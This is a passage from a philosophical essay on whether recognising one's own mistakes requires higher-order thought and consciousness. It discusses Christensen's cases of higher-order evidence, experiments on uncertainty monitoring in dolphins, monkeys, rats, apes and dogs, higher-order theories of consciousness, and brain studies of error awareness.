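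Christensen illustrates the same difference with a scientist who is waiting for a result. On Sunday, she thinks that if a certain reading appears on Monday, her hypothesis is very likely true. She thinks this would hold even if someone put a drug that impairs her ability to judge explanations in her Monday coffee, since the drug would not affect the experiment. But if she learns on Monday that the reading has appeared and that her coffee was drugged, she should not be confident in the hypothesis. A faulty instrument would be different, because she can see on Sunday that its reading would be worthless.

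Higher-order evidence can even require people to set aside good reasons. In another of Christensen's examples, a man works out from "All bulls are fierce" and "Ferdinand is not a fierce bull" that Ferdinand is not a bull. He then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people hopeless at such puzzles while they feel normal. Christensen thinks the man should become less confident in his answer even if he is among the 20% the drug doesn't affect. The premises still guarantee the answer, and he may still see that they do. But he can't argue that he must be immune because his answer is right, since people the drug does affect could say the same.

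Aisha needs a higher-order state to distrust her conclusion that she has enough fuel, even if she thinks of her brain as a faulty calculator. She has to pick out the conclusion as her own and recognise that it may be false, which means having a state about a belief. If the unreliable result had instead come from a pocket calculator that often fails at high altitude, she could distrust the number on its screen without thinking about her own mind.

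Training could produce the same behaviour without such a thought. A pilot trained to turn back above a certain height will be safe even if she has never heard of oxygen shortage, and an animal might learn to be cautious whenever it feels dizzy. But Aisha feels fine and has had no such training. She combines the altimeter reading with general knowledge about pilots and applies the result to a conclusion she has just reached. The next day she could do the same with news about a drug and a belief about bulls. It is hard to see how a creature could respond so flexibly without being able to think about its own conclusions.

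Disagreement is partly ordinary evidence and partly higher-order evidence. Christensen imagines two friends who always split restaurant bills equally and are equally good at mental arithmetic. One calculates that each owes $43, and the other says $45. The first friend should become much less confident in $43, partly because the second answer is evidence about the bill and partly because one of them must have made a mistake. Melis and Blakey suggest that learning to deal with disagreement may be how children come to treat beliefs as evidence, and so begin to have thoughts about thoughts. The chimpanzee experiment with a competitor does not test this, because the competitor sometimes had evidence that the chimpanzee lacked. In a closer parallel to the restaurant case, both animals would receive the same clues and choose different boxes. A chimpanzee that then became less sure of its choice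 might be wondering whether it had misjudged the clues.

Philosophers disagree about whether Aisha should change her mind about the fuel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues against the view that she should. Suppose the readings guarantee that there is enough fuel. They still guarantee it after Aisha has looked at the altimeter. If people ought to believe what their evidence guarantees, she ought to go on believing that she has enough fuel. If she also ought to suspend judgement, she must break one rule of rationality to follow another. Christensen accepts something close to this, holding that higher-order evidence can force even an ideal thinker to fall short of an ideal.

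"Level-splitters" hold that Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably does not support this. Sophie Horowitz points out that this odd combination seems to allow absurd reasoning. If Aisha were in this situation many times and trusted her conclusion each time, she could count each conclusion as a success and infer from her perfect record that thin air never affects her. "Steadfasters" say that she should dismiss the warning, but it would be reckless to set off over the Pacific on that basis.

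Many philosophers therefore think that Aisha should become less confident about the fuel. On this view, a rational person in her position needs to be able to think about her own beliefs, but it doesn't follow that every rational creature does. A gazelle in thin mountain air may make more mistakes than usual about predators, and it can't guard against these mistakes as Aisha can. But it has no altimeter and knows nothing about oxygen, so it isn't ignoring any evidence that its judgement is poor.

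## Animals that act on their own uncertainty

Many animals behave differently when they are likely to get something wrong. Psychologists study this in two main ways. In one, they offer an animal a test with a large reward for a correct answer, and let it decline the test for a smaller but certain reward. In the other, they let it look again before it chooses where to search for food. An animal that mostly declines the tests it would fail, or mostly looks when it lacks information, is adjusting to its own uncertainty. If it does so because it thinks "I may be wrong about this", it has a thought about its own belief, as premise 2 requires. But it is much easier to show that an animal adjusts in this way than to show that it has this thought.

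### Declining a hard test

In 1995, J. David Smith and his colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind, with a single bottlenosed dolphin. Hampton describes the task in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*. The dolphin heard a tone and had to press the left paddle if its frequency was 2,100 hertz and the right paddle if it was lower. The lower tones started at 1,200 hertz, and the dolphin made more mistakes as they approached 2,100. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current tone with a very easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed this paddle after low tones but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100.

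The dolphin may only have been reacting to the tones. Those just below 2,100 hertz had often led to mistakes and no reward, so it could have learned to press the third paddle whenever it heard one. Hampton suggests testing this with a new range, such as 3,100 hertz against anything from 2,200 to 3,099. A dolphin with a general way of handling uncertainty should decline the difficult new tones immediately, while one that had learned about particular tones would have to learn which new ones to decline. The dolphin also tended to hesitate over difficult tones, and could have treated its hesitation as a cue. Or it may have pressed the third paddle because it wasn't strongly drawn to either of the other two.

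Robert Hampton's own experiment with two rhesus monkeys, published in 2001, avoided most of these problems. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test. If it took the test and picked the picture it had seen, it got a favourite food. If it declined, it always got a food it liked less. It had to decide before the test pictures appeared, so it could not have been reacting to its hesitation over them. On some trials it had to take the test.

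These forced tests show how well the monkey would have done if it had never declined. Suppose it remembers the picture half of the time, and otherwise guesses among four pictures. On forced tests it will be right with a probability of

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625,

or about 63% of the time. If it declines tests at random, it will also get about 63% of its freely chosen tests right. If it declines only when it has forgotten the picture, it will get all of them right. So if the tests are otherwise alike, greater accuracy on chosen tests shows that the monkey's decision depends on something connected with its memory on that particular trial.

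Hampton's monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen the test. They declined more often after long delays, and nearly always declined when Hampton had shown them no picture. They could not have learned which pictures were difficult, because the pictures changed every day. They might have chosen by noticing whether they were alert or distracted, but that would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture made them alert. Hampton tentatively concluded, by elimination, that the monkeys were inspecting their own memories.

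Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted this design for rats in 2007. In *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, Crystal (2019) explains that each of three rats heard a noise and had to classify it as short (2 to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 to 8 seconds). Before the levers for answering appeared, the rat could poke its nose into one hole to take the test or another to decline it. A correct answer earned six pellets, a wrong answer earned none and declining earned three. The rats declined more often when the noise was close to the boundary between short and long. Their accuracy also fell more steeply on these difficult noises when they had to take the test than when they had chosen to.

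A rat that guessed between the two levers would also earn three pellets on average, so declining brought hardly any extra food but protected the rat from getting nothing. The rats' behaviour therefore looks as much like caution about food as like insight into their own minds.

Crystal himself came to doubt that the experiment showed metacognition, because of a model that Smith and others published in 2008. In the model, each lever attracts the rat more strongly the further the noise seems to be from the boundary, while the sure reward is always equally attractive. The rat does whatever attracts it most. Suppose that a noise of 3.62 seconds seems clearly short to the rat on 50% of trials, close to the boundary on 40% and clearly long on 10%. If the rat must take the test, and is right half of the time when the noise seems close to the boundary, its accuracy is

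0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7,

or 70%. If it can decline, it will do so on the 40% of trials when neither lever is very attractive, and its accuracy on the rest will be 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. The rat does better on chosen tests although it has never assessed its own chances.

Crystal points out that the same model explains the behaviour of Hampton's monkeys if the impression of the noise is replaced with a memory that fades over time. It even explains the trials without a picture, since the monkey then has no memory to compete with the sure reward. Hampton (2019) still argues that some monkey behaviour appears to depend on introspection. Comparing chosen with forced tests cannot settle this, because it shows that a rat or monkey uses some trace of what it has perceived or remembered, but not that it has a thought about that trace.

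### Betting on an answer already given

An animal can also show uncertainty after it has answered. Nate Kornell and his colleagues trained monkeys to bet a large or small number of tokens, which they could exchange for food, on each answer before finding out whether it was correct. They bet more after correct answers, and still did so when they moved from a perceptual test to a memory test, so they hadn't just learned which images were difficult. Hampton notes, however, that the monkeys made smaller bets after slower answers, so they could have used their own speed as a guide in both tests.

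In an experiment published in 2008, Adam Kepecs and his colleagues looked for such a signal in the brains of rats. The rats smelled mixtures of two odours and went to one side if the first was stronger and to the other if the second was. While each rat waited to see if it would get a reward, the researchers recorded from neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Many of these neurons fired differently after correct choices and errors, even for the same mixture. The easier the mixture, the less uncertainty they signalled after a correct choice and the more they signalled after an error. In another version of the task, rats could give up waiting and start a new trial, and they were more likely to do so when the signal would have indicated high uncertainty.

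A simple model can explain why errors on easy mixtures produce the greatest uncertainty. Suppose the rat chooses the first side whenever the mixture seems to contain more than 50% of the first odour, and its impressions are normally distributed around the true figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows how far from 50% its impression would be on average.

| True share of the first odour | After a correct choice | After an error |
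|---|---|---|
| 52% (difficult) | 9 points | 7 points |
| 68% (easy) | 19 points | 4 points |

With the easy mixture, the rat makes an error only when its impression is far from the truth, and even then the impression usually falls just on the wrong side of 50%. A brain can therefore produce the pattern that Kepecs found by representing only how far the impression is from 50%, which is how strongly the mixture smelled of one odour or the other.

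Finding a confidence signal in an animal's brain does not show that the animal uses it. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* makes this point about neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys, from which researchers can estimate how confident a decision was. The evidence is better for rats, which act on their uncertainty by giving up waiting for a reward. *Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence* cites work by Lak and colleagues in which inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex of rodents affected their confidence.

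A rat that gives up waiting comes closer to recognising a mistake than one that declines a test, because it has already made a choice and now acts as if it chose badly. But it need not believe the choice was wrong. If its only evidence is the smell that led to the choice, its confidence can fall to 50% but no lower, as in the simplest of Fleming and Daw's models.

### Looking again before choosing

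In 2001, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter tested whether chimpanzees, orangutans and children look for more information when they are uncertain. They hid food in one of several tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. The participants could bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. Apes and children looked more often when they had not seen where the food went, and usually chose immediately when they had.

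In *Do apes know that they could be wrong?* (2010), Call varied the conditions to test the simplest explanation, that a hungry ape searches until it sees food. The apes looked less when an experimenter shook the tubes so that they could hear where the food was. Melis and Monsó report that apes also double-checked the food's location when the stakes were high or when checking took little effort. Call named this the "passport effect", after travellers who know that they have packed their passports and check anyway.

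A traveller who checks her bag for her passport may be thinking that her memory could be wrong, or only that the passport could have fallen out. The apes' behaviour fits either kind of thought. But they sometimes looked again after seeing where the food was, so they were not just searching until they had information about it.

Charlotte Belger and Juliane Bräuer tried a similar test with pet dogs in 2018. They hid a reward behind one of two V-shaped fences, each with a gap at the corner that a dog could look through before choosing which fence to walk around. The dogs checked more often when they hadn't seen the researchers hide the reward. They showed only a slight tendency to check more for better rewards, so the evidence for a passport effect was weaker than in apes. Checking did not always make the dogs more successful. Belger and Bräuer suggested that some dogs may have been too excited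 to stop themselves from running to the nearest fence.

Great apes also look for things other than food. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (Jordan, Allritz and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which chimpanzees and orangutans peered over a barrier to find a suitable tool, and did so more often if they had not already seen the tools. Jordan and colleagues asked whether capuchins look for the particular information they lack. Nine monkeys chose among three cups, each with an upper and a lower compartment. Only one cup had food in both. The monkeys could stand to see into the top or crouch to look through a transparent shelf at the bottom.

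The monkeys peeked more when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent, but they did not adapt their peeking to where they had seen the food go. They should have stood up if it went into the bottom compartments and not the top ones, and crouched in the opposite case. In a follow-up that prevented them from peeking too early, they chose the best cup 52% of the time after a suitable peek and 46% of the time otherwise, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

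In another experiment with sixteen monkeys, some cups had lids, and the monkeys needed to find a cup that was open and full. Again they peeked much more when they could not see the cups, but not in the places that would have shown them what they were missing. Jordan and colleagues conclude that capuchins can detect that they lack information without knowing what that information is. The monkeys may also have found it hard to work out what each kind of peek would reveal, even if they knew what they wanted to find out.

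### Monkeys that predict their own success

The strongest recent evidence comes from an experiment in which macaques had to weigh their own chance of success against ordinary odds. In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) trained four macaques to choose between two patterns of moving dots. The chosen pattern then turned 90 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise, and the monkey had to judge whether most of the dots were moving left or right. The monkey could not predict which way the pattern would turn, so it could not work out the answer in advance.

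In the white pattern, between 3% and 75% of the dots moved together, so the task ranged from very hard to easy. A correct answer always earned juice. In the blue pattern, all the dots moved together and the task was easy, but a correct answer earned juice only some of the time. The number of blue dots, from 10 to 90, indicated the chance of juice, from 10% to 90%. To choose well, a monkey had to compare its chance of succeeding at the white task with the chance that the blue task would earn juice.

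All four monkeys chose the white pattern more often when it was the better option, but they did this less well than the 23 people who did a similar task. The people gave about equal weight to their own chance of success and to the odds of a reward, whereas the monkeys relied more on the odds. One monkey's chance of success influenced its choices in the right direction only when the white pattern was fairly easy.

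A monkey could have managed this by learning that clearer movement usually brings more reward. Miyamoto and colleagues therefore compared trials on which the white pattern was equally difficult. Sometimes the monkey had chosen it over a blue pattern that was likely to bring a reward, which would make sense only if the monkey was especially confident. The monkey was more accurate on these trials than when the blue pattern had been a poor alternative (p = 0.013). The researchers argue that this result makes sense only if the monkeys assessed their own likely performance on each trial.

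They also found that activity in a brain region called area 45a tracked the monkey's chance of success, while activity in a neighbouring region tracked the odds of a reward. When the researchers disrupted area 45a with ultrasound in three of the monkeys, those monkeys began to avoid the white pattern even when it was the better choice. They still judged the direction of the dots as accurately as before, so the ultrasound had affected how they chose a task but not how well they did it.

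This is good evidence that macaques treat uncertainty about their own performance differently from uncertainty about the world, but it doesn't show that they think about their beliefs. Someone deciding whether to jump over a stream also has to predict her own performance, and she can do this by thinking about the stream and her legs. The comparison of equally difficult patterns also has a simpler explanation. The same dots may look clearer on some trials than on others, perhaps because the monkey is more alert, and seeing them more clearly could make the monkey more willing to choose the pattern and more likely to succeed.

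### One declined test, explained twice

Peter Carruthers, who holds that people know their own beliefs by applying mindreading to themselves, has argued since 2008 that none of this behaviour requires thoughts about thoughts. His alternative is easiest to see in a single trial, such as one in which one of Foote and Crystal's rats hears a 3.62-second noise and declines the test.

According to the metacognitive explanation, the rat judges that the noise was probably short, notices that it is unsure, and thinks something like "I may be wrong about that noise". It takes the three pellets because of this thought.

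On Carruthers's explanation, beliefs and desires come in different strengths, and weak ones are enough to explain why the rat declines. The noise leaves it with a weak belief that the lever for "short" will bring food. If the strength of this belief is 0.55, the lever is worth

0.55 × 6 = 3.3

pellets, slightly more than the sure reward. But the prospect of getting nothing also makes the rat anxious. If its anxiety counts against the lever as much as losing one pellet would, the lever is worth only 2.3 pellets and the rat declines. After a noise of 2 seconds, the belief might have a strength of 0.95. The lever would then be worth 5.7 pellets, and the rat would have little to be anxious about. In both cases its beliefs are about levers and food. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, similarly explain such choices as the result of first-order estimates of risk.

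Carruthers explains why animals look again in much the same way. When two options attract an animal almost equally, anxiety can keep it from choosing and prompt it to do something that usually brings more information, such as moving its head or peering into a tube.

This explanation allows animals more intelligence than Smith's model of competing attractions does. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, agrees with Smith that simple learned associations do not explain what primates do in these experiments. But he thinks researchers often confuse deliberately controlling one's thinking with having thoughts about it. A monkey might keep a picture in mind on purpose without considering whether it remembers the picture.

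To decide between the explanations, an experiment would have to separate how strong a belief is from how reliable it is. Watching more rats decline difficult tests will not do this, because a rat that monitors its beliefs will be unsure exactly when those beliefs are weak. Suppose a monkey discovers, in several different tasks, that it makes many mistakes under red light even though the answers seem obvious. It then meets a new kind of task under red light, and the answer again seems obvious. The monkey should take the test if only the strength of its belief matters, but it should decline if it can think of its own judgements as unreliable, much as the pilot Aisha should doubt her calculation at high altitude.

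The monkey might still have learned only that red light means less food. To check this, the researchers could let it bet on the answers of a partner working under ordinary light, while its own side of the room stays red. If it accepted those bets but declined its own tests, it would be distinguishing its own judgements from its partner's. The more the new task differed from the earlier ones, the harder it would be to explain the result without supposing that the monkey was thinking about its own judgement.

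### Asking where the food is

In *Basic Questions* (2018), Carruthers argues that questioning is a basic attitude in its own right, like believing or wanting. On his account, an ape that peers into a tube has a question such as "Where is the food?", which makes it look around until it has an answer. The question is about food, so the ape can have it without any idea of what knowledge is. People naturally say that the ape wants to know where the food is, but Carruthers thinks this is misleading, because knowing is a mental state and a desire to know therefore seems to be a higher-order state. Carruthers and Williams use this account to explain why animals search for information.

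The account works well when an ape has not seen where the food went. An ape that saw where it went already has an answer, so Carruthers needs something more to explain the passport effect. He can say that the ape's belief is not completely firm, and that a better reward makes the ape more anxious about being left with nothing, so it wonders again where the food is.

The capuchins are a harder case. A monkey asking "Is there food in the top of that cup?" would have a reason to stand up, and one asking about the bottom would have a reason to crouch. Monkeys that peek without regard to which information they lack may have only a very general question, such as "Which cup?", or no question at all. Jordan and colleagues suggest that a feeling of uncertainty may simply prompt the monkeys to look around.

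Carruthers and David Williams later made a small concession to those who attribute metacognition to animals. In *Model-free metacognition*, they borrow the idea of a "model-free" system from theories of learning. Such a system stores how well an action has worked without representing why. An animal could learn in this way when to concentrate harder or search its memory for longer, guided by how unpleasant the effort feels and how often it leads to a reward. Carruthers and Williams are willing to call this metacognition because the animal would be regulating its own mental activity, but it would not have a theory of its own mind or any beliefs about its beliefs.

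### Feelings about how a task is going

The French philosopher Joëlle Proust attributes more to animals than Carruthers does, but less than the metacognitive explanation does. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, she discusses metacognition broadly, as monitoring and controlling activity aimed at getting information, such as trying to remember a picture or tell two sounds apart. She thinks animals can monitor such activity through feelings.

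These feelings depend on how the activity is going. Someone trying to read a smudged telephone number may make out the digits slowly and keep seeing one of them as a 3, then as an 8. She feels uncertain and may stop or hold the paper closer to the light before she has formed any opinion about her eyesight or her beliefs. Proust thinks an animal's feelings can likewise indicate whether its attempt to perceive or remember something is likely to succeed. The feeling is an evaluation of the attempt, and the animal doesn't need the concept of belief to have it or act on it.

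Proust and Carruthers therefore disagree about whether a rat is uncertain about its own attempt to classify the noise, as Proust thinks, or about whether the lever will bring food, as Carruthers thinks. Two findings give Proust some support. Kornell's monkeys continued to bet sensibly when the task changed from perception to memory, as we would expect if they were responding to a feeling that both tasks produce. Miyamoto and colleagues found that macaques process their own chance of success separately from the odds of a reward, although both affect how likely they are to get juice. Carruthers can reply that a brain may estimate two kinds of risk in two places without representing either as a risk of being wrong. The disagreement will be hard to settle by watching what animals choose, because the feelings Proust describes would affect behaviour in much the same way as weak beliefs and anxiety.

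Whether monkeys introspect matters for premise 2, the claim that recognising a mistake requires a higher-order state about one's own belief. If Hampton is right that some monkeys introspect, they have higher-order states without language. That would count against Bermúdez's view that only creatures with language can think about thoughts, unless a monkey can inspect its memory without having a thought about it. Hampton allows that a monkey might detect only whether a memory is present, without being aware of what it is a memory of. Such a monkey would have information about its own mind, but it would not be judging that any of its beliefs is false.

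If Carruthers is right, the experiments don't count against premise 2. The animals avoid mistakes without recognising any, so they are not examples of creatures that recognise a mistake without a higher-order state. But the experiments do make premise 1 less attractive. A rat that declines tests it would probably fail, or an ape that checks a tube when a lot is at stake, seems to be dealing sensibly with its own fallibility. Anyone who denies that such animals are rational has to explain what they should do instead. Melis and Monsó count Call's apes, Foote and Crystal's rats and Hampton's monkeys among the animals that respond to evidence without reflecting on it.

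Proust's position poses the most direct challenge to premise 2, because it allows that an animal can evaluate its own thinking without having a thought about a belief. Calling a feeling of uncertainty a higher-order state because it concerns the animal's own mental activity would make premise 3 harder to defend, just as it would for the brain's reward signals. A better defence of premise 2 is that the feeling falls short of recognising a mistake. A proofreader may feel that something is wrong with a sentence and reread it before she has identified a mistake, and she may then find that the sentence was correct.

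## Whether recognising an error has to be conscious

A proofreader who finds a mistake in her own work and thinks "I was wrong about that spelling" is in a higher-order state. According to premise 3, she must also be reflectively conscious, or at least able to be. This claim needs an argument, though it can seem obvious because people who realise that they were wrong usually know that they are realising it. Many thoughts are unconscious. For example, someone may give up on a crossword clue at breakfast and have the answer come to her on the train, presumably because she went on working on it without knowing. Perhaps thoughts about one's own beliefs can be unconscious too.

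### How a thought makes a belief conscious

The philosopher David Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, starts from the ordinary idea that a mental state is not conscious if its owner is wholly unaware of it. A conscious state must therefore be one that its owner is aware of being in. On his higher-order thought theory, this awareness is a thought. Suppose a woman at a bus stop consciously believes that the bus is late. She has that belief and, at roughly the same time, a separate thought that she believes it. If she had only the belief, she might still look at her watch, but the belief would be unconscious. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, explain that a thought could be enough because thinking of something as present makes a person conscious of it, even if she can't see or feel it.

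If the second thought also had to be conscious, she would need a third thought about it, and so on without end. Rosenthal avoids this by holding that the second thought is usually unconscious. It becomes conscious only if she has a further thought about it, which he takes to be rare. Gennaro, in *Consciousness*, gives the example of his own desire to write a good chapter. While he writes, the desire is conscious, but his attention is on the chapter and the computer screen. When he turns his attention to the desire, his thought about it becomes conscious too, and he is introspecting.

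| What the woman at the bus stop has | Result |
|---|---|
| The belief that the bus is late | An unconscious belief |
| The belief, and an unconscious thought that she has it | A conscious belief, with her attention on the bus |
| The belief, a thought that she has it, and a further thought about that thought | Introspection, with her attention on her own belief |

Reflective consciousness is conscious awareness of one's own mental states, so it corresponds to the last row. In the middle row, the woman has a thought about her own belief, but that thought is not conscious. If Rosenthal is right, a higher-order state is not enough for reflective consciousness. The best-known version of the higher-order thought theory therefore counts against Premise 3, even though the premise looks most natural to people who accept the theory.

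A defender of premise 3 could lower the standard and count the middle row as reflective consciousness, since the woman is at least aware of her belief. But a thought makes a belief conscious only if it is the thought that one has the belief *now*. Someone who thinks "I was wrong" has normally given the belief up, so judging it false does not make it conscious. Rosenthal also requires that the thought not seem to rest on observation or inference. Parrott imagined working out from his nervous habits that he believed his neighbourhood was unsafe. That thought would not make the belief conscious in Rosenthal's sense.

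A better defence is that the argument about rationality concerns what a creature is able to do. A creature that can think "I believe that the bus is late" needs no new concepts to think "I am thinking that I believe that the bus is late", so a creature that can judge its own beliefs false might always be *capable* of becoming conscious of doing so. This is plausible, but having the right concepts may not be enough. Most people soon get lost in sentences like "He thinks that she thinks that he thinks that she knows", although they have all the concepts involved. A creature with a more limited mind might manage only one level, so that it could judge one of its own beliefs false but never notice that it was doing so.

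### What the other theories imply about a gazelle

Other theories of consciousness differ on whether a creature without the concept of belief can be conscious of anything. David Armstrong and William Lycan have defended inner-sense theories, on which a mental state is conscious when its owner perceives it, much as one perceives things outside. Perceiving something does not require a concept of it, so a gazelle might be conscious of seeing a lion without having a concept of seeing.

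Carruthers once held a dispositional version of the higher-order thought theory, in which a state is conscious if it is merely available to a system that could produce a thought about it. He thought that having a separate thought about every conscious state would take up too much of the brain, so evolution was unlikely to have produced this. Rosenthal objects that being disposed to think about something does not make anyone conscious of it. A man who would think about his grandmother if someone mentioned her is not conscious of her all day. Rolls (2020) reports in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* that Carruthers has since given up this theory and now holds that first-order states can be conscious without any higher-order thoughts.

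First-order theories explain consciousness through states about the world. *Animal consciousness might not matter* summarises the version that Fred Dretske and Michael Tye defend, in which an experience is conscious if it has detailed perceptual content that is available for forming beliefs and making decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Ned Block adds that the processes using this content should be distinctively rational. Block's condition connects consciousness with rationality, but this is consciousness of things in the world, such as lions and bushes, and a creature can have it without being aware of its own mind.

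| Theory | What makes a state conscious | A gazelle without the concept of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought | A suitable thought that one is in the state | Has no conscious beliefs, but may have conscious perceptions if it can think about them in simpler terms |
| Inner sense | Perceiving the state | May have conscious perceptions, and perhaps conscious beliefs |
| Dispositional | Being available for such a thought | Has no conscious beliefs, and no conscious perceptions unless it can think about perceptions |
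| First-order | Making the creature aware of the world in a way that can guide belief and action | Can be fully conscious of the lion |

The main objection to first-order theories is that people can perceive things unconsciously. In blindsight, which follows damage to the part of the brain that first receives visual signals, some people say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly what is there more than 80% of the time. Dretske replied that a perception is conscious only if the person can cite it as a reason for what they do. Rosenthal answered that nobody can cite a perception without being aware of having it, so Dretske's reply brings back the higher-order awareness he wanted to avoid.

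On each of these theories, the thought "I was wrong" can occur without being conscious. The inner sense might not perceive it, or it might not be available to the rest of the mind. This is least likely on the dispositional theory, because a mind that can think about its own thoughts may well make most of them available for further thought. Premise 3 is therefore safest on the dispositional theory, although that theory's main defender has abandoned it.

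### Finding the step that failed

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls offers a different reason to connect higher-order thought with consciousness. He argues that people have thoughts about their thoughts because such thoughts help them to repair plans. Suppose that Nadia needs a projector in the village hall on Friday. Her plan has four steps:

1. She will ask Omar for the key to the school.
2. Omar will give the key to the caretaker.
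3. The caretaker will fetch the projector from the school.
4. Her sister will connect it.

On Friday there is no picture on the screen because the caretaker never went to the school, but Nadia knows only that the plan has failed. Rolls calls this a credit assignment problem, a term from research on neural networks, where an error at the output does not show which of many connections caused it. A network can solve the problem over hundreds of training trials, but Nadia's plan was for one occasion. If she changes steps at random, she may replace her sister, who would have done her part well.

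Nadia can do better by going back over the plan. Suppose that she was 95% sure of the first step. She thought that if each earlier step succeeded, the second had a 90% chance of success, the third 60% and the fourth 90%. The chance that the plan would first go wrong at step three was then

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.34,

and the chance that it would go wrong anywhere was

1 − (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.54.

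Given that it went wrong, the probability that step three was the cause is about 0.34 / 0.54, or 64%. Next time she can collect the projector herself and leave the other steps as they were.

Rolls thinks this kind of correction requires *syntactic* thought, which tracks how the parts of a plan fit together, such as who is to give what to whom. Such thought does not have to be in a natural language like English. He proposes that people are conscious when they use a system that has such thoughts about its own reasoning. In his view, a system that only made plans would not be conscious, even if it used language perfectly, and neither would a program that checked another program by fixed rules.

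Rosenthal replies that a faulty step will usually conflict with something else the person believes, and that this conflict is enough to locate the faulty step. He seems to be right in Nadia's case. She can't tell from the missing picture alone which step failed, but she also knows that the caretaker is forgetful. She can think about him, the key and the school, and work out that he probably never fetched the projector, without thinking about her own thoughts.

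Rolls has a stronger case when the fault lies in how someone reached a conclusion. Suppose Nadia expected the caretaker to fetch the projector because he had promised to "get the hall ready" and she assumed the projector was kept in the hall. To discover her mistake, she has to remember what she concluded and why. She may then also check what else she concluded from the same assumption. This is a good reason to think that higher-order thoughts are useful, but it doesn't show that they have to be conscious. Rolls finds it implausible that a system could think about its own thoughts without it feeling like anything. That is weak evidence, because anyone who tries to imagine such thinking will draw on examples they remember, which are the conscious ones.

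Rosenthal holds that consciousness adds little to what a thought does. He cites experiments by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues in which people made better choices between complicated products when they had not deliberated consciously. A large replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015 found no such advantage, so the experiments are poor support. Rosenthal also argues, independently of those experiments, that thinking is rational because of how the contents of thoughts are connected, and that thoughts have their contents whether or not they are conscious. For example, "The caretaker is ill" is a reason to doubt "The caretaker will fetch the projector" in either case.

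He accepts that people are better at applying explicit rules, as in long sums, when they think consciously. He says this is because they put the steps into words, which both improves their reasoning and makes it conscious. Anyone who can say "It is raining", he argues, could as easily say "I think that it is raining", so they must have a thought about their own thought ready to express. *The utility of conscious thinking on higher-order theory* (2012) disputes his general conclusion and argues that conscious thinking is valuable even if the higher-order thought theory is true.

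Rosenthal's argument is convincing about the belief that becomes conscious, but less convincing about the thought that makes it conscious, because that thought has its own content. If Nadia learns that a new medicine has made her too trusting all week, the thought "I believe that Omar will give him the key" helps her see that this belief may be mistaken. The pilot Aisha could distrust her conclusion about fuel in the same way. Thoughts about beliefs can therefore improve reasoning even if being *conscious* of those thoughts adds nothing. Rolls might be right about why minds have such thoughts, but premise 3 would still be false.

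### Mistakes that people do not notice

Experiments on error detection can test whether a mind is able to register its mistakes unconsciously. When people press the wrong key in a fast task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative wave, called the error-related negativity, within about a tenth of a second. A positive wave, the error positivity, follows a few tenths of a second later.

Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, studied these waves in twelve students who had to look away from a target that suddenly appeared to one side. This is difficult because the eyes tend to jump towards anything new, and people who briefly look the wrong way often don't notice. After each trial the students judged whether they had made a mistake. The early wave was about the same size whether or not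 they had noticed the error, but the later wave was much larger when they had. The students slowed down only after errors they had noticed.

People can correct mistakes of this kind without noticing them. In *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task*, 14 people did a similar task. They first looked the wrong way on 27.5% of trials and were unaware of about half of these errors. They immediately corrected 93.1% of the errors they had not noticed, compared with 63.5% of those they had. Perhaps the errors they corrected fastest were harder to notice.

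The same thing happens with hand movements. Ficarella, Rochet and Burle recorded muscle activity in *Becoming aware of subliminal responses* and found that people often start to make the wrong response but stop before pressing the key. People correct all these partial errors but are poor at noticing them. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* reports that people also repair some typing errors without being aware of it.

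Other studies confirmed the connection between awareness and the later wave. O'Connell (2007) extended the work from eye movements to hand responses. Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011), in *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, asked 14 adults to press a key for some signals but not others, and to press a second key if they realised they had made a mistake. The later wave appeared after reported errors but not after unreported ones.

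The claim about the early wave has held up less well. Shalgi and Deouell challenge it in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*. People who are unsure whether they have made a mistake may say that they have not, so some "unnoticed" errors may have been half noticed. In an earlier experiment, Shalgi and Deouell had asked people to bet money on their judgements about their answers. When confident people bet heavily that a wrong answer was right, the early wave was smaller than after errors they had recognised. *Error awareness and the insula* describes other studies, including one with eye movements, in which people were less likely to notice an error when the early wave was small. The way people report errors can also cause half-noticed errors to be counted as unnoticed. If people have to press a button only when they notice a mistake, they may not bother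 when they are in doubt, as *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* points out.

*A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* argues that the brain can detect errors unconsciously. Even if the early wave is smaller after unnoticed errors, it still occurs, so the brain must be registering them. A strong early signal may also cause people to notice an error, which would make the wave larger after noticed errors even though the process that produces it is unconscious. This is a reasonable reply to the finding that the wave varies in size, but it does not address the worry that people half noticed the errors after which the wave appeared.

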